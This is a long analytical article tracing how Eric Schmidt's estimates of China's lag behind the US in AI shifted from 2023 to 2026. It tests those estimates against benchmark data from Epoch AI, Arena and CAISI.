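# Eric Schmidt's claim that China trailed the US in AI by two to three years, and how he revised it

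## What Schmidt claimed in 2023 and 2024, and his reasons

Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, said several times in 2023 and 2024 that China was about two to three years behind the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). He attributed much of the lag to a shortage of advanced chips, which US rules barred American firms from selling to Chinese buyers. He changed his account in November 2024, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted when he spoke at Harvard that month, and later said he had been wrong.

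Schmidt was making three claims. The first was about the size of the gap, which he gave as the time between the first American model reaching a given level of performance and the first Chinese model reaching it. The second was about the gap's cause, and the third was a forecast of who would win in the end. One could be right and another wrong, since China could have been two years behind for reasons unrelated to chips, or two years behind in 2024 and ahead in 2030.

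### Schmidt and the chip controls

Schmidt stayed at Google, and then at its parent company Alphabet, until 2020. By then he was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body that Congress set up in 2018. The commission reported in March 2021. Later that year he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank on US-China technology competition, which he chaired and partly funded, according to a profile in TIME by Bergengruen (2024).

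He also had a lot of money invested in AI. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he told Stanford students in 2024 that he would "essentially invest in everything" because he could not tell who would win. Fortune (2020) had already noted his start-up stakes and "huge holding" in Alphabet alongside his warnings about China, and suggested that he was stoking fear to get more public money for AI. These investments would have given him an incentive to describe China as close behind, but chip policy gave him an incentive to describe it as far behind.

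In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on advanced chips. American firms now needed a licence to send these chips to any buyer based in China, military or not, according to a Center for Humane Technology podcast correction. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for the controls, said on a July 2024 panel that they covered a handful of high-end chips good for training large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), plus the machines for making such chips (Aspen Security Forum, *The China Challenge*, 2024). China had the engineers and money to make its own chips if it could get those machines. Most other chips were still exported to China without a licence. In October 2023, the department tightened the rules to include the A800, which Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had been selling to China. The A800 was a cut-down version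 of Nvidia's A100 that stayed within the 2022 limits.

Schmidt's commission had asked for something close to this, so whenever he traced China's lag to chips, he was also vouching for a policy he had pushed for. In March 2021 the commission urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse China export licences for advanced chipmaking tools by default, a policy of "presumptive denial", according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. It also wanted to formalise American regulators' old practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. That month, in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021), Schmidt said the commission had picked hardware as the place to hold a lead because software ideas spread in both directions and neither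 side keeps an advantage for long. At Aspen three years later, he congratulated Estevez on stage and said of the chip limits, "We had recommended it in the report we did."

### The size of the gap

Schmidt gave the figure of two to three years in an interview with TIME. The interview took place no later than 7 September 2023, when *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) quoted from it. He said he had just been in China "for the first time in three years" and based his estimate on that trip. At a Harvard forum in October, he put the lag at "a couple years", according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*. He repeated that estimate in a talk at Stanford. The talk predates May 2024, since he described a TikTok ban as something the government was still trying to pass, but it became news only in August, when *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's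 IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) and other articles reported it.

Schmidt made the best-known version of the claim on 7 May 2024, when he told Bloomberg TV that the US was ahead by "two or three years probably", which "in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* has a longer quotation, in which he also expected the lead "to continue for a while". Bloomberg recorded him on the sidelines of SCSP's own AI expo for "national competitiveness" in Washington.

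Two weeks later, on 21 May, the magazine Noema published an interview with Schmidt, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, in which he put the US lead at "about two years" and added, "Two years is not very far away". His estimate had barely changed, but he no longer described the gap as an eternity.

Schmidt cited no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) to support these estimates, and he named no Chinese model that had matched an American one after a measured delay. He relied on what he had seen and heard. He told Noema that nearly every project he came across on his latest trip to China had been built up from Western "open-source models", meaning models that anyone could download and adapt. He later said that one meeting had convinced him of a lag of two to two and a half years, as recorded in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. A visitor sees only what his hosts choose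 to show him, which may not include models still in training, though one with Schmidt's experience can probably tell who is copying whom.

### The cause

By May 2024 Schmidt had four reasons for the lag, which the Chinese-language news site BlockTempo collected from his Bloomberg and CNBC interviews:

- The Trump and Biden administrations had limited China's access to the fastest chips, Nvidia's above all.
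- Developers had too little Chinese text to train on, since the web pages, books and research papers that go into language models are mostly in English.
- Money was short, with foreign investors pulling out and the economy weak.
- Chinese tech companies had gone for profitable apps over the underlying platforms.

Schmidt's main reason was China's shortage of chips. He raised it at Harvard, at Stanford, with Noema and at Aspen, and at the SCSP expo he called it China's biggest obstacle, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. His other reasons seem weaker. At Harvard he said that Chinese developers were struggling to find enough Chinese text, but when discussing what keeps AI in the hands of a few companies, he told the students "Data is not your problem" and said that talent and algorithms were. He admitted to Noema that China was investing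 less "for reasons I don't fully understand". It's also hard to see why a preference for apps would put China two years behind, since ByteDance, the maker of TikTok, is heavily focused on apps, and Schmidt said at Aspen that it and Alibaba were the only Chinese companies doing significant training of large models.

The chip controls were supposed to make China lag by raising the cost of building the largest models, which take enormous computing power to train and run. A developer without the best chips can use slower ones, but "you just need more of them", so Schmidt called the controls a "cost tax". If the chips run at a third of the speed, the developer needs roughly three times as many, plus the electricity to run them and the networking to connect them. This added expense makes a shortage of money more damaging, so two of his four reasons, chips and money, partly overlap.

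At Aspen, Schmidt said American chips had two to three times the performance of those China could get. He said Nvidia's next design, Blackwell, would make that five times, and another doubling would make it ten. He expected this growing gap in chips to widen the lag between models too. "My guess is we'll get a few more years ahead of China," he said at Stanford, where he also claimed a ten-year American advantage in the most advanced chips. His prediction of a growing lead in models is the most vulnerable part of his position, because a shrinking lag would count directly against it.

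Estevez, on the same Aspen panel, was more guarded. He said the Chinese company Huawei was already making a "decent AI chip" by brute force, though it was not quite as good as the A100. He did not think the controls would stop China completely, and said the US would have to keep advancing too.

### The winner

Schmidt was inconsistent about who would win. At Harvard in October 2023, he said of China, "They're going to win," in the same answer in which he said it was a couple of years behind. Seven months later, at the SCSP expo, he said of the US, "We're the likely winner if we don't screw it up." Barinka and colleagues report that he also said there that China was ready to win if it could get the hardware. His estimate of the gap had hardly changed between October and May, so it can't explain the change in his forecast. More likely, he had become more confident that the chip restrictions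 would hold.

Schmidt said in Noema that the chip policy was not "ultimately dispositive" and that China could still get there, though it would take longer. This contradicts BlockTempo, which took "eternity" as a hint that China could never overtake the United States and so confused the size of the lead with the final outcome. By July Schmidt was more cheerful. He said at Aspen that the US was "in much better shape than I expected", but he didn't go as far as predicting a US victory, only that no Chinese AI platform would become a worldwide standard as TikTok had.

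His advice changed less than his forecasts. Whether he called the US lead long or short, he wanted the country to keep developing AI. In April 2023 he opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He told TIME that year, "If we stop running, they will catch up."

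### Earlier estimates, and other people's

Schmidt had been estimating the American lead since at least 2017. At a Washington summit that November, he predicted that it would continue "over the next five years" and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to 'get its act together'* (2017). On that forecast, China would have been closing in by the end of 2022. In February 2021 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the US was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", and that the Chinese were well ahead in face recognition. The South China Morning Post covered the hearing in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*.

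Schmidt's estimate of the gap rose from one or two years in 2021 to two or three in 2023, over the period in which the controls came in. This doesn't show that the controls added a year, because the two ranges overlap and he was talking about different things. In 2021 "AI" included face recognition, while in 2023, after ChatGPT, he mostly meant large language models. Much of the lag also existed by February 2021, before the controls began in October 2022. The controls may still have made more than a year's difference if China would otherwise have caught up, which seems to be how Schmidt saw it. At Aspen he recalled his own "doom and gloom" of two years before, when he had feared that China would catch up. But his estimates of the gap can't show what would have happened without the controls.

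Other people who followed Chinese AI gave similar figures. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, June 2023), the researchers Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese AI researchers put their own language models "at least two or three years behind". Like Schmidt, the three attributed the lag partly to chips. Of the Chinese models they studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese-made ones. They gave as much space to causes missing from Schmidt's list of four, such as dependence on research published abroad and censorship rules that make it risky to offer a chatbot that talks freely. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Schmidt, arguing that China's lag left the United States free to regulate AI, and they quoted him as one of those who had used China as a reason not to.

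Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, gave a somewhat lower figure, using a more exact method. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to produce models that did as well on various benchmarks. That is a time lag in the strict sense, but only for one model, which was already old when Schmidt went to China.

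The closest match to Schmidt's estimate came from Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba. Le (2024) reports in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* that Tsai said in April 2024 that China's tech companies were "possibly two years behind" the top American ones. Tsai said the chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba and would be a problem in the short run and probably the medium run, though he expected China to make its own advanced chips eventually. Alibaba had reason to stress the restrictions, because it had cited them the previous November when it cancelled the spin-off of its cloud business, but it had less reason to exaggerate how far behind it was. Tsai was speaking on the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owned almost 2 percent of Alibaba.

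## How he revised the claim from November 2024 to late 2026

In July 2024 Schmidt told his Aspen audience that the US was in better shape than he had expected. In talks and interviews that November and December, he said its two-year lead was gone. He gave most of them while promoting *Genesis*, a book on AI that he wrote with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and the late Henry Kissinger.

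### November and December 2024

The earliest of these appearances with a firm date was at a Harvard forum on 18 November. According to The Harvard Crimson, Schmidt said that he and other experts had always expected AI software to leak to China but had thought they could hold back the hardware, "and it worked for a while". Chinese firms now seemed to have assembled "enough chips to pull it off". He also pointed to China's plentiful electricity and state subsidies, saying that the Chinese "over-invest in key areas". In May he had listed a shortage of money among the causes of China's lag, so he had now reversed himself on two of his four reasons, chips and money.

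He was blunter in a Bloomberg interview about the book, saying of his old estimate, "I'm now wrong". The quotation on CEOInterviews is undated, but the book and the models he mentioned suggest November. He said that in "the last couple of weeks" China had released rivals to the best American models, which he had never thought possible. He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model, transcribed as "Hongyong", which is probably Tencent's Hunyuan. He said China either had caught up or was "very close behind".

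On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* on 24 November 2024, Schmidt recalled telling the same programme two years earlier that the US had a two-year advantage. "It looks like it's over," he said. If he had the date right, he was using the two-year figure before the 2023 trip he had credited for it. He said China had released three models in the past month that he considered as powerful as the American ones. "We don't fully know" how it did this without Nvidia's best chips, he said, but he suggested a great deal of money and talent. Zakaria, who told viewers that he advises Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, didn't ask which three models Schmidt meant.

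Schmidt first gave a figure for the new gap in *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a podcast from his own think tank, SCSP. The episode is undated, but it opened a series of advice to "the incoming administration", so he recorded it between the November 2024 election and Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. It was most likely late November or December, because he said ChatGPT had launched only two years earlier. He said he had judged the Chinese to be two years behind on his last trip to China with Kissinger, and "They are now six months behind in one year". Moments later he added that "the important thing is they've caught up".

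He gave several explanations in the podcast. The Chinese had invented and invested a lot, and there was "lots of evidence that they've evaded the sanctions". He said most of their gains had come from building on Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model family, which matches what he had told Noema in May about Chinese projects and Western models. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, had recently produced good models without Llama, and they were especially strong at "planning". He probably meant the reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) that DeepSeek had previewed online on 20 November.

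Schmidt's most striking evidence was that a company he was funding had begun training on Chinese models because they were better than American ones. "Holy crap," he recalled saying. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a start-up that wants to train its own version of a model usually needs one it can download, and OpenAI's and Google's best models could not be downloaded. The company's choice could mean only that Chinese developers had overtaken Llama, Meta's downloadable model.

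On 15 December, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-15-24* (2024), Schmidt said he used to think the US was "a couple of years ahead" but that China had caught up in the last six months. He named DeepSeek as one of the programs that had caught up, despite the "extraordinary efforts" of two administrations to withhold powerful chips. By this account, China was already closing the gap in July, when he congratulated Estevez on the chip limits on stage at Aspen.

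All the firmly dated statements came before the two DeepSeek models that made the company famous. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, its full reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. The ABC interview was eleven days before V3, and the Harvard forum was nine weeks before R1. So neither release can have changed his mind, though they may have made him more confident. He was relying on the Chinese models of that autumn. He named some of them, which he had not done when he put the lag at two to three years, but he still cited no benchmark.

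### The "turning point"

On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1 came out, The Washington Post published an article by Schmidt and the AI researcher Dhaval Adjodah. They called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point" in the global AI race, according to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025). Schmidt had already given up his old estimate two months earlier. The article was about China's new ability to compete with the big American companies using fewer resources.

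That explanation differs from the one he gave in November, when he talked about enormous amounts of money and enough chips to do the job. The difference matters for policy. If Chinese developers caught up by getting round the export controls, better enforcement might slow them down, but if they caught up by needing less computing power, even perfect enforcement would achieve less than its supporters hoped.

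Schmidt and Adjodah called for more open-source AI development in the United States and more investment in infrastructure, including Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced a week earlier. They also urged the leading laboratories to share their training methods. None of the requests in Xinhua's summary concerns chip controls.

In February he told the Financial Times that most of the top American models were closed and that western countries would have to build open ones or risk losing to China, according to Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*. The Hindu's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for open source AI models amid DeepSeek’s* reports his warning that China would otherwise become the "open-source leader" while the rest of the world went closed. He wanted investment to make open models more accessible to western universities.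 In the SCSP podcast, at most a few months earlier, he had stressed the danger of open models, because users can remove their safety guardrails fairly easily. He now seemed more worried that China would lead in open models.

### Chips and money again

For the rest of 2025 Schmidt talked less about how far behind China was and more about what it was trying to do. In July he visited Shanghai as a guest of the city, so he was unlikely to dwell on China's weaknesses. He praised China's "remarkable achievements" of the past two years and called for talks on questions such as whether AI should control weapons or replicate itself, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025).

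Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reports that Schmidt revised his view on the All-In podcast in September 2025. He had previously thought the two countries were competing on an equal footing, including in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at every kind of mental task. Now he thought the Chinese were "doing something more different than I thought". They were putting AI into consumer apps, robots and everything else. American chip restrictions and a lack of capital, two obstacles that China had apparently overcome in November 2024, were again slowing its work on AGI.

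By December 2025, Schmidt had warned at a Harvard Kennedy School forum that China might fall behind the US because of restricted access to funding, Chang reports in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. About a year earlier, also at Harvard, he had said that heavy Chinese investment was helping to close the gap. Both could be true if the state was subsidising chips and power stations while private investors stayed away from the huge data centres that AGI might need, but he doesn't seem to have connected the two remarks.

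Schmidt (2025) wrote in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, published in TIME on 11 December, that American laboratories "continue to lead the push" towards AGI. He argued that China was betting on adoption instead, with a government plan that aimed for 90 percent integration of AI across key sectors by 2030. He credited R1 with showing that a company could build a highly capable model without the best chips. He saw America's greatest risk as "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". In 2024 he had treated the race as a single contest that the US was likely to win if it kept its lead in models, but he now thought the US could lose even if it kept that lead.

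### Six months, again

Schmidt gave his next figure at another SCSP event in the spring of 2026. He spoke of DeepSeek's V4 release as the previous week's news, and Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) dates that release to 24 April, so the talk took place around the start of May. According to a rough machine transcript, CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he said that he had worked with the Trump and Biden administrations on restricting chips, and that the policy had seemed to succeed but had recently become less effective. He said Chinese developers were using clever software to get close to the top American models on much weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips. A year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but he now thought it was within six months.

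A clip of the talk spread on Chinese social media in June. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, checked the clip and found it genuine. Its report, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), says he put the gap at under six months and compared that to nanoseconds in his world. He said he liked having a real competitor, but not one so intent on spreading open models that nobody controlled. DeepSeek's V4 was an odd occasion for the new estimate, since Trivium China thought it clearly lagged the leading American models. V4 did fit what he said about hardware, because DeepSeek had adapted it closely to Huawei's chips and designed it to get more out of limited computing power.

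He gave the same figure in a discussion with the economist Alan Blinder. ZN.ua's Ukrainian report of 1 July, *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, summarises the discussion as an admission that export restrictions had failed to stop China. He repeated the figure on 22 October at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, where he said the gap had been one to two years and was now about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also said that China had the advantage in the cost of its models and how quickly it put them to use, that most countries would end up using Chinese models, and that China was not America's enemy. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its short summary may favour the remarks that suit it, but the six-month figure matches what he had been saying in America since the spring.

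### How well the statements fit together

| Date | Schmidt on the size of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US two to three years ahead | Analytics India Magazine |
| 18 November 2024 | US falling behind (the newspaper's paraphrase) | The Harvard Crimson |
| Probably November 2024 | China has caught up or is "very close behind" | CEOInterviews |
| 24 November 2024 | Two-year US lead over; China "very close" | CNN |
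| Probably November or December 2024 | China six months behind; also "caught up" | SCSP |
| 15 December 2024 | China has caught up | ABC News |
| About the start of May 2026 | China within six months; one to two years behind a year earlier | CEOInterviews |
| Reported 1 July 2026 | China half a year behind | ZN.ua |
| 22 October 2026 | China about six months behind | China Daily |

The Harvard entry is the only one that puts China ahead. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (2024) refers to China's "newfound lead", but nothing it quotes from Schmidt goes that far. His remark about finding enough chips to "pull it off" describes a country catching up, and six days later on CNN he called the Chinese "very close", which suggests he thought they were still behind. He may have said something stronger that the reporters left out. More likely,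 they took his complaints about American mistakes, electricity and subsidies to mean that the US had already lost its lead.

"Caught up" and "six months behind" are harder to reconcile, since he used both in the same podcast. They agree only if six months hardly matters, but he has argued that it could matter enormously. In that podcast he said that the first country to have AI systems do AI research would start improving faster, and that a rival who reached the same point later would stay behind. At Harvard he said that a lead of even a few months "can get amplified". Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, describes how he told SCSP's expo in June 2025 about an imaginary competitor six months behind the US that realises it will never catch up and has to consider bombing its opponent's data centres. By May 2026 he was describing six months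 as a matter of nanoseconds. These views of six months are compatible if a short lead is trivial while people do the research but decisive once machines do it. Even then, "caught up" poorly describes a country that, on his own theory, might be about to fall permanently behind.

A bigger problem is that his later accounts of his own estimates are inconsistent. In May 2026 he said that a year earlier, in the spring of 2025, he had believed in a gap of one to two years. But by that spring he had told ABC that China had caught up and told SCSP that it was six months behind. In September 2025 he gave a different account, saying he had thought the two countries were level. He probably misdated his old view. He might instead have raised his estimate in early 2025 without giving a figure in public, and his later remarks about scarce chips and capital would fit a lower opinion of China, but those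 remarks came after the spring and he presented them as a change of mind. Either way, the shrinking gap in the 2026 reports isn't new, because he had cut his estimate to six months by January 2025 at the latest and gave the same number in 2026.

Schmidt has also announced the failure of the chip controls more than once. He said in November 2024 that they had "worked for a while", in September 2025 that they were slowing China down, and in May 2026 that they had recently begun to lose their effect. The first two statements can both be true, because the September remark was about AGI, and controls could hold back the most expensive research while failing to keep China's current models far behind. But in May 2026 he was talking about current models, and he described the failure as recent even though he had reported it eighteen months before.

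Schmidt's most complete reversal was about how widely Chinese AI would be used. At Aspen in July 2024, he expected that no Chinese AI platform would become a worldwide standard as TikTok had. In October 2026, he expected most countries to run on Chinese models, although he still thought the best American models were six months ahead.

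## What measurements of the gap show

Several organisations have measured the gap Schmidt was estimating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared US and Chinese models from 2023 to December 2025 and found that China trailed by seven months on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, the month Schmidt told Bloomberg it was two or three years.

### Time lags and score gaps

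Schmidt gave the gap as a time lag in years, but most headlines report a score gap, the difference between the best American and best Chinese results on the same test at the same date. A score gap can be read off a leaderboard, but working out a time lag requires a history of scores and release dates.

Epoch AI tracks the gap over time using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released so far and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

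A small difference in scores can mean a lag of many months. In December 2025 the best American model in Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The difference was less than 6 percent, yet no Chinese model had matched o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The number of months a point represents depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of nearly nine points represented seven or eight months of progress. Before April 2024, according to Epoch AI, the top score was rising about half as fast, so the same gap would have taken more than a year to close.

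Stanford University's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), compares models by their ratings on Arena. On this website, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes are converted into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464, a gap of 2.7 percent. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent, even with the same votes. The 39-point difference is more informative. On a chess-style scale, a model rated d points higher should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the American model would win about 56 percent of the votes between the two.

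By that measure the American lead had become much smaller. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. Those ratings imply that GPT-4 would have won at least 85 percent of the time. In February 2025 the difference was five points, or 0.4 percent, so the lead was wider in March 2026 than a year earlier. The Next Web (2026) contrasts the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those look like results from tests with right and wrong answers, which can't be compared with Arena ratings.

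### Was China two to three years behind?

Epoch AI's scores and release dates make it possible to test Schmidt's claim directly.

| Model | Country | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | US | 30 November 2022 | 116.6 |
| GPT-4 | US | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | China | 6 September 2023 | 100.2 |
| Yi-34B | China | 2 November 2023 | 117.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | China | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 |
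| GPT-4o | US | 13 May 2024 | 128.5 |
| o1-preview | US | 12 September 2024 | 135.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 |
| o1 | US | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 26 December 2024 | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 |

Taken literally, Schmidt's claim of 7 May 2024 means that China's best model was only as good as the best American model at some point between May 2021 and May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI then offered versions of GPT-3, and Google had announced but not released a larger model, PaLM. Epoch AI has no scores for these models, so the nearest substitute is GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, reached GPT-3.5's level in November 2023.

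DeepSeek-V2 then matched the original GPT-4. DeepSeek released it on the day of Schmidt's Bloomberg interview, so he couldn't be expected to have tried it. But even the day before, the best Chinese model in the table matched an American one from 17 months earlier, a gap well short of two years. The score gap was also small, with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo less than two points ahead of DeepSeek-V2. At least on this index, OpenAI had improved little on GPT-4 in a year, which made the company easier to catch.

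Schmidt's September 2023 estimate holds up better. It implies that China had reached the American level of September 2020 to September 2021, when GPT-3 was the obvious model for comparison. Baichuan2-13B, the highest-scoring Chinese model available when TIME quoted him, scored far below GPT-3.5, so China was at least nine months behind. It's hard to say how much further behind it was, because Epoch AI's scores begin in January 2023 and its method couldn't have found a two-year lag that September even if there was one. Epoch AI also has no scores for several Chinese models of the time, such as InternLM-20B.

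Ding estimated that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. If so, they had matched it by mid-2022, over a year before Schmidt made his estimate. By then they were past GPT-3 but short of GPT-3.5, so they could have been about two years behind, but probably not three. Schmidt's estimate was soon out of date anyway, because Alibaba's Qwen-14B raised the best Chinese score to 111.8 before the end of the month.

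Schmidt may have meant something looser, that China would need two to three years to build its own GPT-4. On that reading, China would have matched GPT-4 between March 2025 and March 2026. DeepSeek-V2 did so 14 months after GPT-4's release, though the tie isn't certain because the error ranges overlap, running from 118 to 128 for DeepSeek-V2 and from 119 to 130 for GPT-4. R1 was clearly ahead, since even the bottom of its range, 136.9, is above the top of GPT-4's. It came out 22 months after GPT-4, so even on this stricter test China beat Schmidt's earliest date by two months.

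### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The usual comparison, between DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, overstates China's lag. V3 came out seven and a half months after GPT-4o but scored eight points higher, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had already matched GPT-4o after four months. V3 is closer in score to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that scored 136.4 points and came out three and a half months before V3. V3 may have been somewhat weaker at first than its score suggests, because Epoch AI gives a single score to the original and an improved version from March 2025.

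R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and scored four points higher. It scored three points lower than the full o1, which had come out five weeks before it (or nearly seven, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 5 December). DeepSeek didn't come within a point of o1 until it updated R1 at the end of May 2025, more than five months after o1 came out.

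Arena users saw almost no difference between R1 and o1, which were five points apart in February 2025. By that measure, R1 was level with the American leader within weeks. On Epoch AI's index it was about five months behind, but the two models' error ranges overlap, so a tie is possible. Arena measures which answers people like, however, and voters may not notice that one model can solve harder problems.

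### "Caught up" and "six months"

Schmidt was right to tell CNN on 24 November 2024 that the two-year lead was over, though by Epoch AI's data it had ended well before, and he went too far in saying China had "caught up". The best Chinese model then available with an Epoch score was Qwen2.5-72B, which was about level with GPT-4o from May and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June. That lag matches the "six months" he gave in the SCSP podcast at about the same time. The leading American models were six or seven points ahead of Qwen. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online four days before the CNN interview, and it may have been closer, since the finished model did well in January.

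Schmidt's least accurate estimate was for the spring of 2025, when, as he later recalled, he believed China was one to two years behind. At the start of that May, R1 and Alibaba's new Qwen3 both scored about 139.3 points, a level the American model o1 had passed in December, so the actual lag was about five months. A claim that China was within a year of the US would have been correct from late 2024 onwards.

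### The gap in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests Chinese models for the US government. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found that the company's models lagged the best American ones. In November, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be China's best model so far, but still behind the best American models.

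In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. It ran nine benchmarks in five areas (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and CAISI estimated both together from the results.

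On the resulting scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success were 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

V4 trailed by about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI had reason to find a longer lag, since it belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, but it had committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of them to check that it was running the model properly.

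Six weeks later the lag was shorter. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. So Schmidt's estimate of "within six months" was slightly too short when he gave it in early May and about right by mid-June.

An overall figure hides large differences between kinds of task, as CAISI's results for the two Chinese models and GPT-5.5 show:

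| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing bugs in real software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, non-public test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 42% |

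The US and Chinese models nearly tied in mathematics partly because the tests were easy and no model can score above 100 percent. The Chinese models fell furthest behind in hacking and in rewriting whole programs, where a model has to work through many steps on its own. CAISI gave each area equal weight, so a different mix could have produced a noticeably shorter or longer lag.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, widened these differences. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work with spreadsheets and presentations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). With ratings of 1,543 and 1,574, Kimi K3 should win about 46 percent of direct comparisons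 between the two. It did much worse at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test with 41 software flaws to exploit, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

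The figures from the rest of 2026 disagree mostly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a score gap of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead estimated a time lag of three to 12 months in *Red Lines* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation in September. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

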